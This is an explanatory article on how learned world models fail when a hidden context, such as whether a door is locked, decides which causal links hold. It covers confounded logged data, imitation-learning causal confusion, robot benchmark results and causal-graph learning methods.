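# World models when hidden context changes which causal links hold

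## World models, causal graphs and hidden context

Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. A robot that has to cross a building needs to predict whether a push will work, and if it has learned from experience alone, without being told about locks, it may well get this wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, use the door to illustrate a general difficulty for agents that learn how their surroundings work. Whether an action has any effect can depend on a condition that nobody has pointed out to the agent and that it may not be able to see.

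Such an agent's learned predictor is called its world model, or dynamics model. It takes the current state of the surroundings and an action, and predicts the next state or, more often, a probability for each possible next state, P(next state | state, action). A robot usually receives camera images and other sensor readings rather than the state itself. Many of the systems described in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) compress these readings into a compact code and predict how the code will change. They often also keep a running summary of earlier observations and actions, because a single image seldom contains all the relevant information.

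To plan, the agent rehearses. Starting from the present state it picks a candidate action, has the model predict the next state, feeds that prediction back in as the new starting point, picks another action, and continues for a set number of steps. Oh calls the imagined sequence a rollout. The agent can compare several rollouts by their predicted reward and act on the best. An early mistake spoils everything after it: if the model predicts that a push opens a locked door, then the later steps, through the doorway and down the corridor, all start from a situation that will not occur. (There are also implicit world models, which hold predictive information inside a larger network and offer no separate function to query. Planning by rollout needs the explicit kind.)

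Nothing so far has required splitting the state into variables, but we need to split it to say that a push affects the door and not the lamp. Here the variables are the robot's position, whether the door is open, whether it is locked, and whether the lamp is on. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, assume that such a split is given, which is reasonable in a simulator. A robot that works from camera images also has to find the variables.

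### Causal graphs and contexts

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In a world model, the arrows run from the action and the variables at one moment to the variables at the next. For example, the push and the lock each have an arrow to the door's position. An equation computes each variable from its direct causes (its "parents") and some random noise. The equations and noise together are usually called a structural causal model, as in the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

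Pitis and colleagues count one variable as a parent of another if there is at least one setting of all the other variables, and of the noise, under which changing the first variable alone changes the second. The graph therefore includes an arrow from push to door even if nearly every door in the building is locked.

A global graph is a graph drawn by this rule for all circumstances at once. Pitis and colleagues use the example of a robot with two arms. The arms can touch, so in some states the next position of each depends on the other, and the global graph connects everything to everything. While the arms are far apart, neither affects the other, so a graph for these states alone has two unconnected halves. This sparser graph is a local causal graph. The context is the condition that determines which links are active. For the robot, it is whether the arms are within reach of each other,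 and for the door, it is whether the door is locked. In the locked context, the push is a locally spurious variable, meaning that it has no influence on the door in this context but matters in others.

Papers use different terms for context. Zhao and colleagues call it "meta state", and others call it "domain". Rabel and Runge (2025), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, use "regime" for a stretch of time or region of space that a single model describes. They give everyday examples similar to the door. Closing a window stops the exchange of heat, and damage to electrical insulation lets a current flow where none did before.

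An arrow in a causal graph is a claim about what would happen to one variable if someone changed another. An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a from outside, so that A's usual causes no longer determine it. Deng and colleagues explain this with sailors and scurvy. P(healthy | fruit) is the probability that a sailor who happened to eat fruit is healthy, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability that a sailor is healthy when the whole crew has to eat fruit. The two can differ if there is a confounder, a variable such as wealth that influences both diet and health. For an agent, the confounders that matter are those that influence both the action taken and its outcome. They cause problems in observational data, which records someone's usual behaviour without deliberate interventions.

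Suppose the robot trains by day, when most doors are unlocked, and works at night, when most are locked. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Each door still works the same way. Deng and colleagues suggest that causal models may cope better with some distribution shifts, because a statistical model describes one probability distribution, whereas a causal model describes a collection of them, one for each possible intervention.

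### One fixed rule, or several that take turns

There are two ways to describe the door. In one, the world has two rules, "a push opens the door" and "a push does nothing", and switches between them. In the other there is a single rule that never changes: the door opens if somebody pushes it and it is not locked. Both give the same prediction for every combination of push and lock, so no observation could favour one over the other. Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, write the general form as

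Y = R · g(X) + noise,

where the context R is either 1 or 0. When R is 1, Y depends on X. When R is 0 the term drops out, and the link from X to Y goes with it. The equation stays the same throughout.

The resulting description depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the system. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) treats that boundary as the modeller's choice rather than an objective property of nature. Its method adds the context to the system as another variable, which turns many models of a small system into one fixed model of a larger system. The combined graph can contain a loop even if the graph for each context has none. For example, a car's engine drives its wheels when the car goes uphill, but the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill, so the combined graph has links in both directions.

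A causal link can seem to come and go even when the rule is fixed, because the agent sees only part of the mechanism. If its variables leave out the lock, the same push from what looks like the same state sometimes opens the door and sometimes fails. Zhao and colleagues describe much apparent drift in causal rules this way, as a fixed mechanism "seen through a narrow observational window".

The window can also be narrow because some values never occur in it. In *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024) imagine a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. If winter measurements never rise above freezing, the quantity and the temperature look unrelated in the winter data and related in the summer data, even though the rule for the quantity doesn't involve the season. The difference between this case and a disabled link matters for an agent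 that acts. Raising the temperature above freezing in January will change the quantity, whereas pushing a locked door won't open it. Winter data alone cannot show whether the link is disabled or the temperature was just never high enough for it to have an effect.

Rabel and colleagues therefore keep two graphs for each context. A "descriptive" graph contains the links that can appear in that context's data, and a "physical" graph drops a link only if the mechanism itself differs. Data can distinguish the two where the contexts overlap, for instance if the same temperatures occur in both seasons with different results. The local graphs of Pitis and colleagues are closer to descriptive graphs, because they restrict the global rule to a region of states. They hold for interventions that stay inside the region, such as moving one arm slightly while the other is far away, but may not hold for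 interventions that leave it, such as swinging one arm into the other.

The context can also change while an agent works, through the agent's own actions or through its surroundings. For example, an agent can unlock a door with a key, or rain can wet dry soil. In the climate example of Günther and colleagues, soil wetness determines whether heat flow at the surface feeds back on soil moisture.

### Links that vanish and links that change

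If a door is locked, a robot's push has no effect on it. A stiff hinge weakens the effect, and if the door opens towards the robot, pushing closes it instead of opening it. A plain arrow in a causal graph shows only whether an effect exists, so a door that swings freely, a stiff door and a door that opens towards the robot all have the same graph.

Much of the work on "context" in reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) concerns causal links that change in strength. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) varies gravity and pole length in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and gravity and actuator strength in a simulated walker. It uses "context" for any such property that stays constant for a while and affects behaviour, which is broader than a condition that switches links on and off. Under stronger gravity, the pole still responds to a push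 on the cart, but by a different amount. A model for these contexts needs different numbers in its equations, but a separate graph for each context would add nothing because the graphs would all be the same.

One remedy is to give each link a type, such as positive, negative or absent, as Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024) do in *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*. In their game of tag, each player's movement always depends on the other's position, so the arrows stay the same when the players swap roles, but their types switch between chasing and escaping. Zhao and colleagues instead define contexts by which links are present. Their Meta-Causal Graph holds one causal graph per context, and any two contexts must differ in at least one link, so a hinge that halves the effect of a push would not create a new context. A system's success in adapting to new gravity is therefore good evidence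 that it can handle links whose effects change, but weak evidence that it can handle links that disappear, as when a door is locked.

### Four cases of hidden context

A context is hidden if nobody has labelled it for the agent, whether or not the agent could infer it. This definition covers problems that vary widely in difficulty.

The easiest case is a context that is visible in the current state but unlabelled. The bolt is in the camera's view, but nothing marks it as the detail that decides whether pushing works. The two-armed robot is another example, because the state includes the positions of both arms, which determine the distance between them. Billiard balls also qualify, since their positions and speeds show which of them are about to collide. In all these examples the context is a function of the current state, and the learner has to find that function. The Meta-Causal Graph of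 Zhao and colleagues includes such a function by definition. An ordinary world model also has a fair chance of learning it, given varied enough data, since its input contains all the information needed to determine the context.

If the bolt is inside the door, the current image no longer shows whether the door is locked, and the robot can infer the context only from recent history, such as having watched a caretaker turn the key a minute ago. How much history an agent needs depends on what it observes. In the game of tag, one observation reveals who is chasing if it includes the direction of movement, but it takes two in succession if they show only positions. Willig and colleagues give the general condition that the observed sequence must uniquely identify the hidden state. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes a system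 for this case. An encoder estimates the context from a fixed window of recent observations and actions, and the world model takes that estimate as an extra input. If the caretaker turned the key before the window begins, the encoder has to rely on whatever traces of that event remain in the window.

An agent can detect some contexts only by acting. If a robot arrives at a door that nobody has touched in its presence, images, memory and waiting won't reveal whether the door opens. The robot has to push it, and the push may be worthwhile for the information alone. Prasanna and colleagues mention a delivery robot that must estimate the friction of the ground from its load, the torque on its wheels and its resulting speed; a robot standing still would learn little. Once the agent has acted, it can use its memory of the result. A single action may not be enough, however. If either of two locks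 can hold a door shut, opening only one makes no difference that a push could reveal. Willig and colleagues point out that a standard comparison of outcomes would show no effect for either lock.

In the last case, which can coincide with any of the others, the hidden context also influenced the actions recorded in the training data. Suppose the robot learns from the logs of a caretaker who knows which doors are locked and pushes only the unlocked ones. In the logs, a push is almost always followed by an open door. The lock influenced both the action and the outcome, so it is a confounder if the model's input leaves it out. More logs from the same caretaker do not help. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that any information about the state acts as a confounder if the recorded policy (the rule for choosing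 actions) used it and the model lacks it.

In their example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. Deciding in advance to hug has an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Suppose the agent could see which bear it met when the data was collected, and mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, but its model predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone. In the data, hugs go with rewards close to 1. If the agent plans with this model and is offered 0.6 for staying at home, it will go to the forest expecting about 1, though even the best possible behaviour there gives 0.5 on average.

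The model has learned P(reward | visit, hug), in which a hug is evidence that the bear was a teddy. Planning requires P(reward | do(visit), do(hug)), in which the decision to hug doesn't change the probability that the bear is a grizzly. The corrected figure of 0.25 still understates the forest's value, because an agent that looks at the bear before deciding whether to hug can earn 0.5. Rezende and colleagues conclude that the intervention should apply to the policy and not to single actions.

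According to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), this kind of confounding does not arise if the learner observes every common cause of the actor's decisions and the other variables. An agent that learns from its own actions normally meets this condition, because it cannot have acted on a lock it could not see. The forest is an exception because the model there receives less information than the policy did. An agent that learns from someone else's records may not meet the condition. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) draws separate causal graphs for recorded data and for an agent that acts itself, and only the graph for recorded data has an arrow from the confounder to the action. A robot trained on the caretaker's logs will push doors that the caretaker would have left alone, and the logs contain almost nothing about what happens then.

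## How a model fitted to observed transitions goes wrong

Suppose 80% of the doors the robot meets in training are unlocked, but only 20% are unlocked when it is in use, at night. A push opens an unlocked door 90% of the time, because some doors stick, and never opens a locked one. The robot can't see whether a door is locked, and it has one attempt at each. It can push, which is worth 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't, or call for help, which always works and has a net value of 0.6.

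Pushing is the better choice if the door will open with a probability above 0.6, which means that more than two thirds of the doors have to be unlocked. So the robot should push by day and call at night. What it actually does depends on its world model's figure for P(open | push), and a model fitted to recorded transitions gets that figure from the record. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the general formula for a model whose training data leave out the context. For the door it becomes

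P(open | push) = 0.9 × P(unlocked | push) + 0 × P(locked | push).

The 0.9 and the 0 are facts about doors and hold day and night. P(unlocked | push) is the proportion of recorded pushes that happened at unlocked doors, so it depends on which doors are in the data and on who decided to push them. Three things can make it differ from the proportion of unlocked doors among those the robot will face.

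### Averaging over contexts

If the robot collects its own data by day and pushes at random, 80% of its pushes are on unlocked doors, and the model learns P(open | push) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is accurate for daytime doors. Since calling would earn only 0.6 per door, the robot pushes. At night it keeps pushing, but the doors open with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it earns 0.18 per door instead of 0.6.

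Each door opens with probability 0.9 or 0, so the figure of 0.72 doesn't describe any individual door. A model that outputs a single next state and trains on squared error would predict a door that is 72% open. Averaging lowers the robot's reward even by day. A robot that could see the lock would push the unlocked doors and call at the locked ones, for an average reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

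Errors are larger in rollouts than in single predictions. If the robot pushes twice, a model that predicts each step from the visible state alone treats the pushes as independent and puts the chance of getting through at 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. The true chance by day is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.79, because a door that was locked at the first push is still locked at the second. With more pushes, the model's estimate approaches 1, while the true chance never exceeds 0.8. The plan is too optimistic even though the single-step prediction is exactly right and the training conditions match the conditions of use. This is because a failed push is evidence that the door is locked, and the model cannot take that into account.

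### Confounding by whoever chose the recorded actions

If the data come instead from the caretaker, who sees the locks and pushes only unlocked doors, P(unlocked | push) is 1 and the model learns that a push works with probability 0.9. But only 80% of the building's doors are unlocked in the daytime, so if the robot pushes one without seeing its lock, the door opens with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. P(open | push) is therefore 0.9 and P(open | do(push)) is 0.72, even in the same building and at the same hours as the data.

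By day this error is harmless, because pushing is the better choice under both figures. If only 60% of the doors were unlocked, a push would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, less than a call, but the estimate from the caretaker's logs would still be 0.9. Confounding can therefore lead to the wrong choice without any distribution shift. The estimate is still too high if the caretaker sometimes makes mistakes. If the caretaker pushed every unlocked door and, by mistake, a tenth of the locked ones, 0.80 / 0.82, or 98%, of the logged pushes would be at unlocked doors, and the estimate would be 0.88.

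According to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning methods generally assume this problem is absent, but data from passive observation can easily violate that assumption.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos simulated such a case. A patient moves between four states of health over nine hours while a clinician chooses among three intensities of treatment. The clinician knows the patient's risk profile, which affects both the choice and the outcome, but the data omit it. A model fitted directly to the data predicted single steps well, but its error grew quickly over a rollout and stayed large. A corrected model, which uses earlier observations as stand-ins for the missing risk profile, had a smaller error from the second step on. The correction requires earlier observations to contain information about the current profile, which they can if the profile stays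 the same for a patient but not if it is drawn independently at every step.

Yet the policy learned with the corrected model earned only about 1.4% more than the one learned with the naive model. As with the daytime door, a model can be badly wrong about probabilities and still rank the actions correctly. A large prediction error is a reason to worry about a plan, but we can't infer from it how much value the plan will lose.

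### Contexts missing from the data

Finally, the robot may train in a building where nobody locks a door. It pushes at random, so there is no confounder, and it finds that 90% of pushes succeed. That figure is correct for that building, but the robot earns 0.18 at night in the other building, as before.

| Source of the data | Recorded pushes at unlocked doors | Predicted chance of opening | Actual chance where the data came from | Actual chance at night |
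|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pushes, 80% of doors unlocked | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Caretaker who sees the locks | 100% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Random pushes, no locked doors | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The robot makes the same mistake at night in all three cases, but the fixes differ. One possible fix is to add a column to the data that records whether each door was locked. This is enough in the first building, where the pushes are random, because the model can learn 0.9 for unlocked doors and 0 for locked ones. A robot that can tell whether a door is locked will then choose well at any hour. In the caretaker's logs, the column removes the confounder, but the logs still contain no push at a locked door, so the model's prediction for such a push is a guess. Logs from the caretaker who makes mistakes are more useful, because two doors in every hundred are then locked doors that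 somebody pushed. In the building without locked doors, the column doesn't help because it has the same entry in every row.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger sample reduces the random error in an estimate. The standard error is about 0.03 with 100 of the caretaker's pushes and about 0.003 with 10,000, but the estimate is around 0.9 in both cases. Testing the model on logs it did not train on doesn't reveal the problem either, because nine out of ten pushes open the door in those logs too.

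A better learning method cannot always recover the effects of an intervention from observed transitions. Yu (2026) proves this in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* by constructing pairs of environments that produce identical data but respond differently to an intervention. Even a learner with unlimited data and a perfect fit cannot distinguish the two environments in a pair.

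In one pair of environments, the demonstrator always chooses action 0, and the outcome is always 0. Action 1 would also have produced 0 in the first environment, but it would have produced 1 in the second. The records are the same in both because the demonstrator never tried action 1.

In the other pair, the demonstrator uses both actions equally often, but there is a hidden confounder. An equivalent example uses doors. In the first environment, a door opens if and only if somebody pushes it. In the second, pushing does nothing, and timers open half of the doors. The caretaker knows about the timers and pushes only the doors that are about to open. The caretaker pushes the same doors in the first environment. In both environments, half of the records therefore show a push and an open door, and the other half show no push and a closed door. Under do(push), however, the door opens with probability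 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second. Covering every action is therefore not sufficient if the data omit information that the demonstrator used.

Yu then measures the resulting loss as regret, which is how much less value a policy earns than the best possible policy. Suppose action 0 always gives a reward of ½, action 1 gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the demonstrator only ever chose action 0. The data are the same in both environments, so a learner must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both. Its regret is ½(1 − p) where action 1 is good and ½p where it is bad. The larger of these is smallest at p = ½, where both are ¼, so every learner that relies on observational data alone has a worst-case regret of at least ¼. A learner that copies the demonstrator has a worst-case regret of ½. A single trial of action 1 reveals the environment and reduces the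 regret of the policy chosen afterwards to zero, though the theorem doesn't count any regret from the trial itself.

The same calculation works with the values from the door example. Suppose the logs contain only calls for help, and the doors are either all unlocked or all locked. Pushing with probability p has a regret of 0.3(1 − p) if the doors are unlocked and 0.6p if they are locked. Pushing a third of the time minimizes the worst-case regret, which is then 0.2.

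This result concerns the worst case, in a pair of environments designed to be indistinguishable. A learner with good reason to think that most doors are unlocked could expect to do better, but that reason would have to come from outside the data, such as from an assumption about how doors work or from the learner pushing a door and seeing what happens.

### When the observational prediction is correct

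Often enough, ordinary prediction is all that an agent needs. Yu states three conditions under which P(outcome | history, action) equals P(outcome | history, do(action)), where the history is everything that the learner's records contain up to the moment of choice:

- The outcome recorded after an action is the one that the action would have produced if somebody had set it from outside (consistency).
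- Given the history, the demonstrator's choice contains no further information about what each action would lead to (conditional exchangeability). In other words, there is no hidden confounder.
- In every history that matters, the demonstrator chose each of the actions under consideration at least some of the time (positivity).

Random pushing by day meets all three conditions, and its estimate of 0.72 is correct for daytime doors. The caretaker's logs violate exchangeability unless the history shows whether a door was locked. If it does, they violate positivity, because nobody pushed the locked doors.

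The conditions only guarantee correct predictions for the situations that produced the data. Random pushes by day satisfy them, but a model fitted to those pushes still gives the robot wrong predictions at night, because the proportion of locked doors has changed and the history doesn't show whether a door is locked. If it did, and if the data included pushes at locked doors, the predictions would carry over. Yu warns that an optimised policy may favour actions and situations that are absent from the data, where the model is extrapolating. A model that is accurate throughout its training data can therefore still be wrong about the plan chosen with it.

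The two difficulties can also occur together. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies an agent that learns from records with a hidden confounder and then must act in a new setting.

### How large the error is and how it spreads

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, derive a lower bound on the error. They study agents built on large language models that operate several connected software systems, such as a shop's payment and shipping systems. Such an agent may have learned accurately, from many observations, how shipments follow payment updates, and still predict the wrong result when it changes a payment itself.

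Their first theorem is about the best possible predictor of the observed data, judged by squared error. Let f be its prediction for an action and m the true average outcome when the agent sets that action from outside. The expected squared error under intervention is then

variance of the outcome around m + (m − f)².

The expected squared error is the variance, which is unavoidable, plus the squared bias (m − f)². For the caretaker's logs, m is 0.72 and f is 0.9, so the variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202 and the squared bias is 0.18² = 0.032. More data bring the model's estimate closer to 0.9 but don't remove the squared bias.

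Splitting the error this way is standard and applies to any predictor, causal or not. The theorem adds an account of where the bias comes from. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, Song and Cai write the bias as γVμ, where γ is the strength of the hidden variable, V describes how it enters the outcome, and μ is the difference between the hidden variable's average when the action is merely observed and its average when the agent sets it. The lower bound is γ²‖Vμ‖². The door isn't a linear Gaussian system, but the parts correspond. The proportion of unlocked doors is 0.8 overall and 0.8 when the robot pushes, but 1 when the caretaker is observed pushing. Multiplying the difference of 0.2 by the lock's effect of 0.9 gives the bias of 0.18.

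The second theorem describes how the bias affects later variables, again in a linear system. The bias at a later variable is the original bias multiplied by a factor. To calculate this factor, the link strengths along each causal path from the point of the intervention to that variable are multiplied together, and the products for all such paths are added. The extra error at the later variable is the square of the resulting bias, and it doesn't necessarily grow along a long causal chain. A factor of 3 makes the extra error nine times as large, while a factor of ½ reduces it to a quarter. If two paths have factors of 3 and −3, the biases cancel and the later variable has no extra error.

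When Song and Cai raised γ from 0 to 1 in a synthetic test, the mean squared error of a model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while that of a causal model stayed near 0.040. They gave the causal model the true graph, whereas their own system, CausalCompose, has to learn its graph, so the test confirms the theory more than it shows how well a model with a learned graph would do. Longer rollouts widened the gap between the two models from 1.259 to 4.764. The effect of depth, meaning the number of links in the chain, is less clear. The gap was 3.392 at depth 1 and 4.239 at depth 8, but it rose and fell in between, and with six depths a rank correlation of 0.543 could easily be due to chance. Their second theorem gives no reason to expect a steady rise.

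### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Robotics researchers met a version of this problem earlier, in systems that copy an expert's actions without predicting their consequences. The standard account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network trained on the unmasked images has learned to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, it doesn't brake while the light is off, and the light stays off until it brakes.

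The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it also predicts braking, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. The imitator gets the causes of the expert's action wrong, while the robot at the door gets the effects of its own action wrong. Both learners rely on a regularity that the demonstrator's behaviour created and that ends when someone else takes over.

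De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the imitator sees. In the game Pong, the version with the extra information predicted the expert's actions better on recordings it had not trained on, and scored lower when it played. They also point to results from a driving simulator, in which one policy saw the car's past positions and the other did not:

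| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted better drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as the usual cause of such failures when an imitator sees a history of observations.

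An agent often needs history to work out hidden context, such as whether a door is locked. But the same history also shows what the demonstrator was doing, and a learner can come to depend on that instead. To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of the observed variables. They then found the right subset by letting the network act and recording the rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods add information that the recordings lack. In the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to close most of the performance gap. They tested the remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings and left realistic ones to future work.

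### Current robot models under changed conditions

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) measures how well current robot policies perform when conditions differ from their training. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the basket, on which many policies now succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* alters these tasks in 42 ways while keeping them possible to complete. Of these changes, 22 are made before the robot starts and 20 while it is working.

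The 17 policies in the comparison succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of unaltered tasks. Changes made before the task lowered their average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and changes made during the task lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points, with a mean of 26.5. Some of the failures look like that of the robot that keeps pushing at night. Policies still carried out the grasp when the target object had been removed, and they reached for its usual place when it had been moved. According to the benchmark paper, such behaviour doesn't prove memorisation.

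Most of these policies turn images and an instruction directly into movements. Three are "world-action models", which also predict what will happen next, though this doesn't necessarily make them planners. Yu shows that if such a model learns only by reproducing demonstrations, its ideal version chooses the same actions as a direct imitator, because it predicts the future the demonstrator would have produced and then picks the matching action. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is therefore evidence about learning from demonstrations in general, and only indirectly about planning with a world model.

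The average drop also combines the effects of very different changes. Some affect only appearance (object colour, the look of the scene, work-surface texture and lighting). Camera faults and moved cameras change what the robot sees but not what its movements do. A third group changes what an action does. The clearest case is a gripper that stays open at the first attempt to grasp, so the command to close has no effect. Repeated or outdated commands and a brief outside takeover also break the link between the policy's present command and the robot's movement, and an obstacle can stop a familiar movement from reaching its goal. Calibration errors and delays also belong to this group, but they change where or when a command takes effect, not whether it does. The benchmark does not vary mass, friction or stiffness.

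For five of the policies there are separate results for individual changes:

| Change | What it affects | Range of success across five policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.3–97.8% |
| Colour or surface look of an object | Appearance | 86.7–99.2% |
| Texture of the work surface | Appearance | 87.9–96.7% |
| Lighting during the task | Appearance | 90.8–97.5% |
| Camera moves during the task | The robot's view | 12.1–75.8% |
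| Gripper stays open at the first grasp | Effect of an action | 85.9–94.8% |
| Previous command repeats for a short time | Effect of an action | 70.4–86.5% |
| Obstacle appears on the route | Effect of an action | 9.0–21.1% |

The gripper that stays open is the closest match to a locked door, and it did little harm. But unlike a locked door, the gripper works again once the arm has drawn back about seven centimetres, or after a set time, so the robot can succeed by retrying. The obstacle is a harder test because the usual movement fails and the robot has to find another route. Seeing the obstacle didn't help the policies. Four of the five did better when the experimenters froze their camera image for a while, starting just before the obstacle appeared. Cosmos Policy, for instance, succeeded in 50.0% of these trials with the frozen image and 9.0% with the live one. The unfamiliar sight seems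 to have disrupted the policies more than it helped them.

Moving the camera also lowered scores sharply, although it changes no causal link between the robot and the objects. A low score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a policy has misjudged what its actions do.

The experimenters trained the policy π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations recorded under ten of the changes, mixed with 800 ordinary ones. They then tested it on tasks that this extra training had included only in their unaltered form. Its success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera position.

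## Why one causal graph for all contexts is not enough

The driving network described above braked when a dashboard light was on, because the light was among its inputs and predicted braking well. Most world models can make a similar error because they predict each variable from all the others. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2022) calls such models dense. Its example is a robot in a room with a clock and two doors, A and B. A dense model predicts the movement of door A from the robot's action, both doors and the clock. If the clock shows a time that never occurred in training, the prediction for door A can be wrong, even though the clock does not affect the door.

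The simplest causal remedy is to learn which variables influence which, and to predict each variable only from its parents. The prediction for door A then uses only the action and the door's current position, so the clock doesn't affect it.

### How Causal Dynamics Learning finds the graph

Wang and colleagues call their method Causal Dynamics Learning, or CDL. For each possible arrow, it measures how much worse a prediction becomes without the variable in question. To test for an arrow from push to door, CDL predicts the door's next position twice, once with the push among the inputs and once without it. The average gap between the two predictions is the conditional mutual information, or CMI:

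CMI(push → door) = average of log [P(next position | state, push) / P(next position | state)].

The CMI is zero if the push adds no information beyond the other variables. CDL draws the arrow if the CMI reaches a small threshold.

Suppose the state includes the lock, 80% of the doors are unlocked, and the robot pushes at random half of the time. As before, a push opens an unlocked door with probability 0.9, and no door opens by itself. At an unlocked door, knowing whether the robot pushed changes the predicted chance of opening from 0.45 to either 0.9 or 0, for an average log ratio of 0.53. At a locked door, this knowledge doesn't change the prediction. The CMI is therefore 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42, and CDL draws the arrow. For the clock, the two predictions are the same at every door, so the CMI is 0 and CDL draws no arrow.

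Data alone often can't settle which way an arrow points, but Wang and colleagues prove that one test per arrow is enough here. Arrows only run from one moment to the next, so time fixes their direction, and holding all the other current variables constant rules out indirect effects. The proof also requires the agent to observe the whole state, so the lock must be among the recorded variables, though nobody needs to label it as a context.

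The true probabilities are unknown, so CDL estimates them with neural networks. It uses one network per predicted variable, because a separate network for every pair of variables would take too much computation. Each network turns the action and each current variable into equally long lists of numbers, then keeps only the largest number at each position across the lists. To leave a variable out, CDL sets every number in its list to minus infinity, so that none is ever the largest. The same network can therefore predict from everything, from everything except one variable, or from the parents alone, and CDL trains it on all three tasks together. CDL measures the CMI on held-out data.

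CDL can also guide what data the agent collects. It rewards the agent for finding transitions on which the full predictor is more accurate than the parents-only predictor, because these suggest that the graph is missing an arrow. When the graph is finished, CDL drops every variable that the agent can't change and that doesn't affect the results of its actions. It keeps a lock that the robot can't operate, because the lock affects what a push does, but it drops the clock.

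*Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system, GRADER, for agents that have to reach varying goals. GRADER uses standard statistical tests of independence to decide which arrows the graph includes, whereas CDL compares trained predictors. It also alternates between finding the graph and improving the agent's behaviour, because a more capable agent reaches states that random actions rarely reach. Its main limitation is that the graph becomes hard to find when there are many variables.

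### What a single graph fixes

A single graph helps most when some variables never affect the one being predicted. Wang and colleagues tested CDL in a simulated world of ten coloured objects, where an object's colour can depend on other colours but never on any object's position. After training, they replaced the positions with random values far outside the usual range. In one version of this world, CDL predicted the colours with 97.3% accuracy both before and after the change. The accuracy of Neural Production Systems, an earlier method that picks a single parent for each variable according to the current state, fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. Dense models also did much worse than CDL when the noise was extreme, but with milder noise a dense graph neural network roughly matched CDL in this version.

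Ding and colleagues report a comparable gain in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The key and the door were always in the same row during training, but not in the test. GRADER scored 61.4 in the test, while a version with every possible arrow in its causal graph scored 18.3. Under training conditions, they scored 64.2 and 63.8, so the extra arrows did little harm as long as the key and the door were in the same row.

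### Links that are active only in some contexts

Unlike the clock, the push matters at some doors and not at others. The CMI is an average over all doors, so the unlocked ones were enough to produce an arrow. According to Zhao and colleagues, this is true of every link that holds only in some contexts, so a graph learned from pooled data is the global graph of all the contexts in the data.

They assume this about the learning method and don't prove it. In *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) prove a related result, that the local graph of any context is part of the global graph, so moving to a single context can remove links but never add any. A correct global graph therefore has to keep every locally spurious variable, however much data is available.

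Günther and colleagues make the same point about causal discovery in general. Pooled data can reveal the combined graph, but not which links belong to which context. They also warn that splitting the data by context can create false links. In their climate example, soil moisture depends on both rain and evaporation. Among days with dry soil, those with heavy rain tend to have strong evaporation, because otherwise the soil would be wet. Rain and evaporation then look related even if neither affects the other.

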